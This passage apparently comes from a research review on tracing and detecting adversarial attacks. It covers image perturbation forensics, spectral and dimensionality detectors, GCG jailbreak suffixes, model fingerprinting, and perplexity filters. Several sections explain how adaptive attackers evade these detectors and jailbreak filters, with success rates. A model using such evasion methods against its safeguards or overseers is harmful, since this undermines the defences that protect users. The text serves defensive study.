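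JPEG also discards fine detail from the original photograph, so the estimate mixes that detail with the perturbation. A defender always faces some version of this problem. *AdvEst* (2022), which classifies attacks on systems that recognize speakers by voice, notes that the true perturbation is available in training but not in use, when nobody has the clean recording. The 99.4% is therefore an upper limit, and 85.05% is closer to what a defender could achieve.

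The gap was wider for weak attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more low attack strengths for one PGD variant, two of them weaker than any they had used for that variant before, accuracy fell to 97.2% with the true perturbation and to 72.1% with the JPEG estimate. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has reason to use such small perturbations.

They also checked whether the network was actually recognizing the wrong labels that each attack tends to produce, and it apparently wasn't. For photographs of a given class, untargeted PGD and Square attack, which tries random changes without using gradients, produced much the same mix of wrong labels. Those labels seem to depend mostly on the model under attack, so a defender who identifies the algorithm learns little about the outcome.

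Measuring some traces of the attack method requires access to the attacked model. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, observe that PGD moves an image to a region where the network behaves more linearly than usual. They detect this by checking how consistent the network's gradients are around the image.

### Identifying the source model

PGD follows a particular model's gradients, so its perturbations might also reveal something about that model. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked 135 image classifiers that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function (the non-linear step between layers) and the share of weights set to zero. They then trained a small network to infer these traits from the attacks.

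The table shows some of their results alongside those of Nicholson and Emanuele. Yao and colleagues' figures are for one architecture and are averaged over the other three traits. Each trait had three options, so random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

| What the network had to identify | From the attacked image | From an estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
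| Attack and strength, 17 classes | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Model traits, PGD | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Model traits, Carlini–Wagner attack | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| Model traits, Square attack | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Square attack reveals little about the source model, even when the defender has the exact perturbation, because its random search uses only the model's outputs. An attacker can therefore avoid leaving most of the trace of the source model by choosing this algorithm, without knowing anything about the defender's methods.

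Source inference is most useful when an attacker optimizes on one model and uses the result against another, because the attack's traits should then identify the first model. Yao and colleagues found that it works worst when attacks transfer easily. Attacks transferred easily between networks that differed only in what share of their weights were zero, and the inference often confused those networks. Attacks often failed to transfer between networks with different activation functions, and their sources were easier to tell apart.

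The retraining experiments suggested that perturbations that transfer tend to carry features of the target class. Together, these results suggest a trade-off for the attacker. If a perturbation works on many models, any of them can be used to identify its target, but its origin is harder to determine. The reverse may be true of a perturbation that works on only one model, though Yao and colleagues didn't test perturbations built to avoid transfer.

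### Guessing the original class from the wrong label

A defender can learn something about the original image from the wrong label alone. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, recorded which original classes an attack tends to turn into each wrong class. They then used this record to guess the most likely original class from a new wrong label.

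This was right 40.2% of the time for a simple untargeted attack on handwritten digits, compared with 11.1% for guessing. On photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it was right 15% to 19% of the time for untargeted attacks, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. It works because an untargeted attack usually changes the label to the one that is easiest to reach. With DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary, the new label was the one the model had ranked second for the original input in 66% to 73% of cases.

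When the attacker picked the target at random, accuracy fell to between 0.15% and 0.31%, which is no better than guessing. Bayes' rule explains why. For original class $i$ and wrong class $j$,

$$P(i \mid j) \propto P(i)\, P(j \mid i)$$

If the attacker picks $j$ at random from all the other classes, $P(j \mid i)$ is the same for every $i$ except $j$ itself. The wrong label then shows only that the original class was not $j$. No method that uses only the label can learn more, however much data the defender collects, and the attacker loses nothing by choosing this way if any wrong class will do. But a denoiser can often still recover the original class from the pixels.

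### Attacks that aren't on the list

Nicholson and Emanuele's network has to pick one of 17 answers, so it would do so even for a clean photograph or an attack it has never seen. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it distinguishes known attacks once someone has established that one of them was used. Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge that they did not test unknown attacks or attackers who try to disguise their method. An attacker might also imitate another algorithm's fingerprint to mislead an investigation.

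Yao and colleagues did test their network on unfamiliar attacks. It performed fairly well when the new attack resembled one in its training data, such as another gradient attack with the same kind of size limit, and much worse otherwise. *ReLATE+* (2025) only sorts attacks on time-series data into two broad groups, without identifying the exact attack.

Researchers who trace AI-generated images to the model that made them face the same problem and have tested it more directly. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on 17 image generators and also showed it images from 10 others. The classifier's confidence was a good indicator of which images came from unknown generators. Confidence worked least well for fine-tuned variants of known generators, which the classifier confidently attributed to a close relative. A modified version of PGD could plausibly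 cause the same mistake, although attack perturbations are much fainter than the patterns an image generator leaves.

### Suffixes that work on only one model

With text, the defender often has the whole perturbation. A GCG suffix appears at the end of the prompt, so the defender doesn't have to estimate it, and the difficulty is working out what it does. In an ordinary jailbreak, the request before the suffix reveals the subject. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) uses this kind of evidence by training a model to state the intent behind a prompt before answering. Studying what a suffix reveals by itself requires a case where the objective isn't in the request.

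*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for a company to check whether someone else's chatbot secretly runs its model. The prompt asks for a random number, and GCG optimizes a suffix that makes one particular model answer with a number chosen in advance. With four-digit numbers, the three targeted models gave the chosen number 95.2%, 97.0% and 100% of the time, while other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. Suffixes that worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of a model never made the 13-billion version give the number.

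The number isn't visible in these suffixes because Gubri and colleagues banned digits and 445 related words from the search. Without the ban, GCG produced suffixes that contained the number in some form, such as "314", "thirty-one", "XIV" or the French "quatorze". Banning only digits wasn't enough. One suffix for 4713 included "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and a model it was not optimized for consistently answered 4713. For suffixes optimized on Llama 2, the full ban cut the rate at which other models gave the number from 3.82% to 0.13%.

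When the objective is a specific answer, GCG tends to write it into the suffix, but the attack still works when the search can't use the obvious words. A defender then needs the right model to recover the objective. Running the prompt several times on that model gives the same number each time, while a different model shows nothing unusual. The defender also has to compare answers with and without the suffix, because repetition alone isn't conclusive: Vicuna-7B answers "1234" every time even without a suffix.

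(Other models' failure to give the number doesn't prove that it is unrecoverable without the target model. Someone could collect thousands of these suffixes and train a decoder on them, which would be a stronger test.)

The reading also depends on the exact text and setup. Some changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot, made the TRAP suffixes much less reliable. *EverTracer* (2025) found that deleting a few characters could disable the prompts of ProFLingo, a similar scheme. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a successor to TRAP against people trying to evade it. Someone who knew the exact prompts could fine-tune the model until it no longer gave the expected answers, but those who knew only the general method mostly failed.

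Tampering can still be detectable when the number is hidden. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested later fingerprinting schemes from the point of view of someone running a stolen model. For one scheme based on GCG, a filter that measured the improbability of the text separated the optimized prompts from real users' prompts almost perfectly. Someone running a stolen model could therefore refuse to answer the optimized prompts without knowing what answer any of them was meant to produce.

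### Topic words and response formats

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG, with no ban on obvious words, to find 20-token prompts that make a model output a chosen target sentence. These prompts contain no plain request, so any clue to the target has to be in the gibberish. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence. Prompts with more of these tokens weren't significantly more successful, which suggests that the search doesn't depend on them.

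Some prompts revealed the topic in other ways. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in any of the target sentences. A defender who read such a prompt could guess the kind of text the attacker wanted, but probably not the sentence.

*FlipJev* (2026) searched for suffixes that make a model answer "no" to questions about documents. Eight of the nine suffixes it found contain "no" or "false", which seem to be traces of the objective but may not have come from the search itself. Five of the suffixes kept the frame of the search's starting text, which already asked whether the negative answer was accurate.

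Unreadable text can also carry meaning that several models can use. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a gradient-based search to rewrite passages as apparent gibberish, keeping the versions that several models were most likely to translate back. Models that read the gibberish kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of maths problems. This search selected for several models, and all of them could read the content, whereas TRAP optimized for a single model and got suffixes that did not work on others.

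A suffix can also affect the form of the answer. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimized suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then added them to harmless requests. Some suffixes made the model answer in the style of a programming exercise, and others made it repeat itself. Not all of them produced a recognizable pattern, but many jailbreak suffixes may have effects like these that a defender could find by running the model.

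The format of a model's answers is weak evidence of what the attacker wanted. In another of their experiments, they optimized a suffix only to make Llama 2 answer harmless requests point by point. When added to harmful requests, the same suffix got past the model's refusals 67.8% of the time. A similar suffix for answering in verse never got past Llama 2's refusals, but one optimized on Mistral, a less strictly trained model, succeeded there 66.8% of the time. A defender who ran the point-by-point suffix on harmless requests would correctly identify what the search had optimized for, but could still miss that the suffix works as a jailbreak.

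## Frequency artifacts and other statistical signs in images

A defender may be able to detect tampering by checking whether an image has the statistics of an ordinary photograph, without reconstructing the perturbation. The image's frequencies are a natural place to look.

### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up broad areas such as sky, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up fine detail such as fur. For an image of $N \times N$ pixels with brightness $X(m,n)$, the transform computes one number for each wave:

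$$\mathcal{F}(l,k) = \sum_{m,n=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}\, X(m,n)$$

Each Fourier coefficient of an image is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of a wave and whose phase is where the wave's stripes fall. Together, the coefficients make up the image's spectrum. The Fourier transform adds no information, but it can gather a change that is spread thinly over the whole image into a few numbers.

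Photographs tend to have similar frequency spectra. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so low frequencies are strong and high ones are weak. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes this as a natural $1/f$ falloff, meaning that a wave with twice the frequency has about half the strength.

Nothing in a gradient attack makes its perturbation follow the $1/f$ rule. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by the full amount allowed, regardless of how its neighbours move. Suppose a photograph 32 pixels wide follows the rule, with a strength of 56 for the widest waves and 3.5 for waves 16 times narrower. If a perturbation moves each pixel up or down at random by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, all of its waves have a strength of about 1. That is less than 2% of the strength of the photograph's widest waves but more than a quarter of the strength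 of the narrow ones. Real perturbations aren't random, but they should also stand out more among the narrow waves when their spectrum is flatter than the photograph's.

### SpectralDefense

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) built two detectors on this idea in *SpectralDefense*. For the first, they trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images it had classified correctly and kept the successful attacks, which gave them about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. They took the Fourier transform of each image's three colour channels and listed all the magnitudes, about 3,000 numbers per image. They then trained a logistic regression, which classifies an image using a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell clean images from attacked ones. This detector needs no access to the network under attack.

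The second detector also uses the network's response to the image, collecting the feature maps (grids of numbers) that six inner layers produce. It transforms each map as if it were an image, and a classifier then uses the magnitudes or the phases of the result.

The table shows the AUROC for five untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method is PGD without a random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, while the other three can change each pixel by at most 0.03, or about 8/255.

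| Attack | Image, magnitudes | Feature maps, magnitudes | Feature maps, phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | 0.606 | 0.803 | 0.922 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.561 | 0.777 | 0.933 |

A detector that uses the image's own spectrum can detect the three fixed-allowance attacks but is barely better than guessing for the other two. Even against PGD, it would be hard to use where attacks are rare. At its default threshold it caught 93% of attacks, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 6% of clean images.

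It is less clear which frequencies carry the signal. Harder and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and trained a detector on each one separately. For the basic iterative method, the AUROCs from the first band to the last were 0.54, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.59, and they concluded that attacks mainly disturb the middle frequencies. They may have mistaken high frequencies for middle ones. A standard Fourier routine lists nearly every frequency twice, in mirror image, with the highest in the middle of the list. If they divided this list by position, the middle bands would contain the high frequencies and the results would be symmetrical like these. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector that uses 51 image statistics, is based on the premise that perturbations amplify high frequencies.

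### Perturbation size and resolution

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. They used only magnitudes, and for most tests they replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the image detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet.

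They call these figures detection accuracy, but they are only the share of attacks caught. The share of clean images that the detectors wrongly flagged can be worked out from the F1 scores in the same study, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked test images. For ImageNet, the results are:

| Size limit | Attack success with no detector | Image detector: attacks caught | Image detector: clean images flagged | Feature-map detector: attacks caught | Feature-map detector: clean images flagged |
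|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 99.3% | 29% | 98.7% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 91.3% | 45% | 97.3% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 72.0% | 67% | 83.3% | 19% |
| 1/255 | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% | 69.3% | 35% |

On ImageNet, the image detector does no better than chance at a perturbation limit of 1/255, but the attack still succeeds almost every time. An attacker could therefore remove this trace by choosing a smaller limit. On CIFAR-10, though, the attack's success rate falls to 49.6% at 1/255.

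Detection also depends on the type of attack. When Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four components separately on CIFAR-10, the image detector's F1 scores were 94 and 91 for the two variants of PGD but only 60 for FAB, which looks for a minimal perturbation. Guessing would give about 50. AutoAttack normally tries FAB only on images on which the earlier attacks failed, so the combined result mostly reflects the PGD variants.

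Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network on an image's magnitudes, phases and local randomness. Their summary contrasts 99% accuracy for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 with 50% for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. That comparison changes both the attack and the dataset, but the full results separate them:

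| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet | 98.8% | 96.7% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

The attack matters more than the dataset. Shah and colleagues attribute the failures to small perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations, measured as total change divided by total brightness, were 12 times smaller than PGD's on CIFAR-10 and 32 times smaller on ImageNet.

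Perturbation size doesn't fully explain the detector's accuracy. By the same measure, PGD's perturbations on ImageNet were only 1.6 times as large as DeepFool's on CIFAR-10, but the detector was right 96.7% of the time for PGD and 72.6% for DeepFool. Resolution is a likely reason, because the ImageNet pictures had 87 times as many pixels, and a faint regularity is easier to tell from chance when there are more pixels to average over.

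*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) tested how resolution affects detection, using photographs of faces. Its image detector missed 30.7% of PGD attacks on images 32 pixels wide, 4.7% at 64 pixels and none at 128. It missed about half of DeepFool attacks at all three sizes. PGD changes every pixel by much of the permitted amount, so a larger image contains more evidence. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and when there are more pixels it can change each one less. Higher resolution therefore helps a defender mainly against attacks that change the image more than they need to.

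Some researchers argue that the usual benchmark limit of 8/255 allows unrealistically strong perturbations, which makes attacks look easier to detect than they need to be. Perturbations also have a minimum size, because saving an ordinary image file rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels and erases changes smaller than half a level.

Feature maps didn't reliably help detect the minimal attacks either. In SpectralDefense, their phases gave an AUROC above 0.9 for both DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. But when Lorenz and colleagues used the magnitudes of feature maps from a different network, their detector missed 47% of DeepFool attacks and 41% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10, and its F1 scores were close to those from guessing. The studies used different networks and different parts of the spectrum, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain.

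None of these attacks was designed to evade a detector. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are harder to detect because they change the image as little as possible.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Other detectors look at where an image falls among ordinary ones. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, compare an image with a random batch of clean ones, using the activations in each layer of the network to measure distance. They then estimate how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies them by $2^m$. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is an estimate of $m$ around one point. With distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, it is

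$$\hat m = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. If the distances are 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and 4, the estimate is 6.7, because nearly all the neighbours are at about the same distance.

Natural images should have low local intrinsic dimensionality because they vary in relatively few ways. A perturbation can move an image in directions in which natural images don't vary, so Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have higher dimensionality. On CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUROC of 0.989 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.824 for the one-step gradient attack.

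Those results depend on the setup. Harder and colleagues ran the same method on a different network and got 0.853 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the first AutoAttack study, the method's F1 scores on CIFAR-10 were between 47 and 53, which is no better than guessing.

Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to lower the image's LID while fooling the classifier. It failed at least 95.7% of the time. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published later that year, broke the defence with a different attack, so the first result had shown only that one particular search failed.

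### The price of avoiding ten detectors

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss that the search already minimizes. The search then optimizes for an image that the model mislabels and the detector classifies as clean. If it succeeds, it is useful to know how much larger the perturbation had to become to remove the trace.

Carlini and Wagner measured this tradeoff for ten detectors from seven papers, at three levels of attacker knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows the detector's type and how the defender trained it, but has to train a substitute and rely on attacks against the substitute also working on the original.

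The detector with an extra output class caught nearly all unaware attacks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) but no adaptive ones. Evading it increased the perturbation's average length from 2.05 to 2.26. The third attacker, who did not know the detector's parameters, succeeded 98% of the time with an average length of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector. Keeping the parameters secret therefore added almost nothing to the perturbation length that a transfer attack already needed.

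Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against a fully informed attacker, and three added only a little. The table shows how widely the added robustness varied.

| Detector | Images | Unaware attacks caught or undone | Average length, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
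| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Blurring the image first | Digits | 80% | no increase |
| Random dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about five times larger, to 1.1 |

Some of these traces had more to do with the dataset than with the attacks. One detector used principal components, which are the ways a set of images varies, ranked from most to least important. Attacked images of digits had unusually large values in the least important components. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because the borders of digit images are almost always black, while attacks leave faint grey there. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

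Another detector flagged images whose activations were unlike those of training images with the same label. On digits, evading it raised the average length of the changes to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attacks not designed to evade it, because 80% of attacked images looked more typical than the originals.

On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector required the largest perturbations to avoid. It runs an image through the network about 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It still detected 60% of attempts using Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then changed the loss so that the perturbation had to work on many random versions of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The larger perturbations were still invisible to people.

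A perturbation that works on many versions of one network also tends to work on other networks. On images of digits, 90% of these attacks transferred to a network trained on different data. Since perturbations that transfer tend to carry features of their target class, an attacker who removes the sign of tampering used in dropout-based detection may make the objective easier to recover. Carlini and Wagner didn't measure whether removing one trace strengthens the other, but this would be useful to test.

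### Later adaptive tests

An adaptive attack has to change the model's label and also look clean to the detector. It can fail because these aims conflict, and the search may put too much effort into one and miss the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduces a search that wastes less effort, and retests several published detectors, always with a randomly chosen target class.

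Two of the detectors closely resemble spectral ones. The first compares a network's output with that of a second network, which receives a wavelet transform of the image. This transform also splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, but it records where each one occurs. The second detector uses a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, to examine how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. A third detector examines the network's activations. The table gives success rates when each pixel can change by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

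| Detector | Success in the original paper | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet comparison | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |
| Inner-layer activations | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |

Even when the defender rejects half of all clean images (last column), which hardly any service could accept, the attacks often get through. With a limit of about 8/255, all three detectors failed against every attack at a 5% false positive rate. The result for the neighbouring-pixel detector is slightly less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network.

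These results suggest that an adaptive attacker could avoid SpectralDefense too. Harder and colleagues left that question open, but the output of a Fourier transform followed by a logistic regression changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker could follow its gradients as well as the classifier's. The attacker would only need to keep the detector's single score, computed from some 3,000 magnitudes, below the threshold, which doesn't require restoring a natural spectrum. A random forest would be harder to attack because its output changes in jumps, but images that fool both it and the classifier could still exist.

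It is harder to guess how much effectiveness an attack would lose by evading the detector. It might lose little if perturbations with a nearly natural spectrum are common, or a lot if the network depends heavily on the frequencies that the detector measures. Tramèr's theorem linking detection to classification is a reason to doubt that any such detector is robust to every small perturbation.

*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) introduces a deepfake detector meant to withstand changes to a video's spectrum. In an adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole system and optimized a separate change to each video's spectrum. The detector's performance fell from 93.3% on unaltered videos to 66.0%. The detector looks for fake footage rather than perturbations, but the test shows that an attacker can optimize a spectrum directly.

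### Spectral traces and the objective

Spectral detectors from 2026 cover new kinds of attack, but the reported tests include only attackers who don't try to evade them. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026) studied models that sharpen low-resolution images. An attacker had altered the models' weights so that their output looked normal but made a classifier label a war plane a "trailer truck". The detector groups an image's frequency components by frequency, regardless of direction, and averages the strength of each group, which gives 256 numbers per image. Its AUROC was between 0.926 and 0.997 when it was trained on examples from the same kind of model it was tested on.

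The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar models. When trained on two kinds of model and tested on a third, SRCNN, it labelled every attacked image as clean. The attack had strengthened the highest frequencies for the first two kinds but mostly weakened them for SRCNN. A detector trained on all three did well on all three. Reid and colleagues see the failure as a correctable gap in the training data, but it also means that these attacks share no single spectral signature, even though they all have the same aim.

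Conversely, different aims can leave the same signature. In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested images that carry hidden instructions for models that answer questions about pictures. The instructions had five objectives, such as making the model answer in another language, take a political slant or insert spam. One part of their detector uses only the image's spectrum, combining the balance of high and low frequencies with a measure of how evenly the strength is spread across it.

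| Objective | AUROC of the spectral score |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.867 |
| Politics | 0.867 |
| Formality | 0.862 |
| Spam | 0.867 |
| Sentiment | 0.863 |

The score separates altered images from clean ones fairly well, though the test had only 25 clean images. It does this almost equally well for all five objectives, so there is no sign that it distinguishes between them. Zhong and colleagues weren't trying to recover the objective, and a classifier trained on the full spectrum might do better.

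Magnitudes are the part of the spectrum that best reveals tampering, but they leave out much of what a defender would need to work out what the attacker had added. They record how strong each wave is but not where its stripes fall. That information is in the phase, which *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes as closely related to an image's content. When Harder and colleagues used the phases of the images themselves, however, their detector was right only 50.5% to 52.8% of the time.

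## Perplexity and entropy in optimized text

Spectral detectors compare an image with the statistics of ordinary photographs. The closest equivalent for text is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, and language models give them very low probabilities, so perplexity filters were among the first defences tried against them.

### How unlikely a text is

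A language model reads a text one token at a time. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\left(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the third token is replaced with one that had a probability of 1 in 80,000, the product falls to 1 in 2,560,000 and the perplexity rises tenfold to 40, even if the fourth token remains as likely as before.

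GCG produces many unlikely tokens because its loss doesn't depend on how likely the suffix is. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and at most points in a sentence only a small fraction of them would read naturally, so a search that picks whichever replacement makes the reply more likely will usually pick an unnatural one.

A short suffix can still go unnoticed in a long prompt. Ninety tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by ten with a perplexity of 10,000, have a combined perplexity of about 37. Some filters therefore split the prompt into short windows and flag it if any window has too high a perplexity.

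### The first filters

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five open models. They optimized 20-token GCG suffixes on two of them, Vicuna and Guanaco. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. They set each threshold at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests would pass without a suffix.

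At most 1% of the prompts with attack suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed filter.

The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, averaged over the five models. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered dropping so many harmless prompts untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

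They then tested an attacker who knew about the filter and optimized for both low perplexity and the target reply. The more weight the search gave to perplexity, the less often the attack worked, until it did worse than the same harmful requests with no suffix. Their most successful variant got past the model's refusals 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% of attempts could have done both.

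With images, by contrast, adaptive attacks had beaten detector after detector. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the difficulty of searching over text, where GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. They didn't conclude that the sign was unavoidable, and wrote that text optimizers might or might not improve quickly.

The same study found a second sign of tampering, which resembles the effect of cropping an attacked image. When ChatGPT paraphrased the attacked prompts, it usually kept the request and dropped the suffix. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for requests with no suffix (5% and 31%). A defender could look for prompts that the model answers as written but refuses once reworded, and the reworded prompt would state the request in plain language.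 The study did not measure how often this happens with harmless prompts. An attacker could also avoid this sign in principle, because Jain and colleagues found an optimized prompt that made a paraphrasing model return a ten-token adversarial string intact.

### A word-pair filter

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, repeated the test with stronger adaptive attacks and a much simpler filter. Instead of a neural network, they used counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If $C(a)$ is how often token $a$ occurs and $C(a,b)$ is how often $b$ comes directly after it, then

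$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)}$$

The filter estimates probabilities from counts of token pairs, with one added to every count so that a pair missing from the data doesn't have a probability of zero. It uses these probabilities to compute perplexity over every run of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any run's perplexity is 38,276 or more.

Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, which makes the filter very lenient. They used Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each token the same probability would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000. The filter therefore rejects only text that the pair counts predict worse than random guessing would.

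Simple counts have some advantages over a language model. The filter is the same whichever model is under attack, and an analyst can look up which pair of tokens raised the score. An attacker can also check candidate prompts against it with little computation. This makes the test fairer, because a failed attack is less likely to mean only that the attacker ran out of computing time.

The table gives average success rates over ten models and 300 harmful requests. Random search tries token swaps without gradients and places the result in a long, fixed template. The other three new attacks were designed to produce readable text. PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves a long introduction to the request, and BEAST builds a suffix from likely tokens.

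| Attack | No filter | Filter, unaware attacker | Filter, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The published average for unaware GCG attacks is 9%, but the results for the ten models average about 1%.)

Attackers who used GCG or random search without knowing about the filter almost always failed, as in 2023. Attackers who adapted to the filter lost only a few percentage points of success rate on average. The loss was larger on Llama 2 7B, where the success rate fell from 82% to 63% for random search and from 36% to 24% for GCG. The filter only slightly reduced the success of attacks designed for readability, but these were weak to begin with, and random search adapted to the filter easily beat all of them.

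The adapted suffixes weren't fluent, though. For random search, adapting to the filter cut the median word-pair perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the filter's threshold. Measured with Llama 2, the median perplexity fell from 784,487 to 56,338, still far above that of normal text.

A stricter filter caught more of these attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 95% of ordinary text passed instead of 99.9%, random search's success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 62% to roughly 25% at most on the same 50 requests. Few services could tolerate a filter that rejects 5% of ordinary text, and a better search might still find prompts that get through.

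The false alarm rate depended heavily on language. The 99.9% filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. Boreiko and colleagues built the counts from mostly English text and used a vocabulary that splits words less cleanly in some languages than in others. High perplexity means that a text is unlike the text used to build the filter, which can happen without tampering.

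The word pairs may also contain traces of the attack method. On Llama 2 7B, successful GCG suffixes adapted to the filter used far more pairs typical of Reddit than the training text did, while random search stayed closer to that text's overall mix. On Vicuna 13B, random search reused the same small set of pairs for nearly every request. Boreiko and colleagues used these patterns to compare attacks but didn't test whether a defender could use them to identify an unknown attack.

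### The attacks or the optimizers

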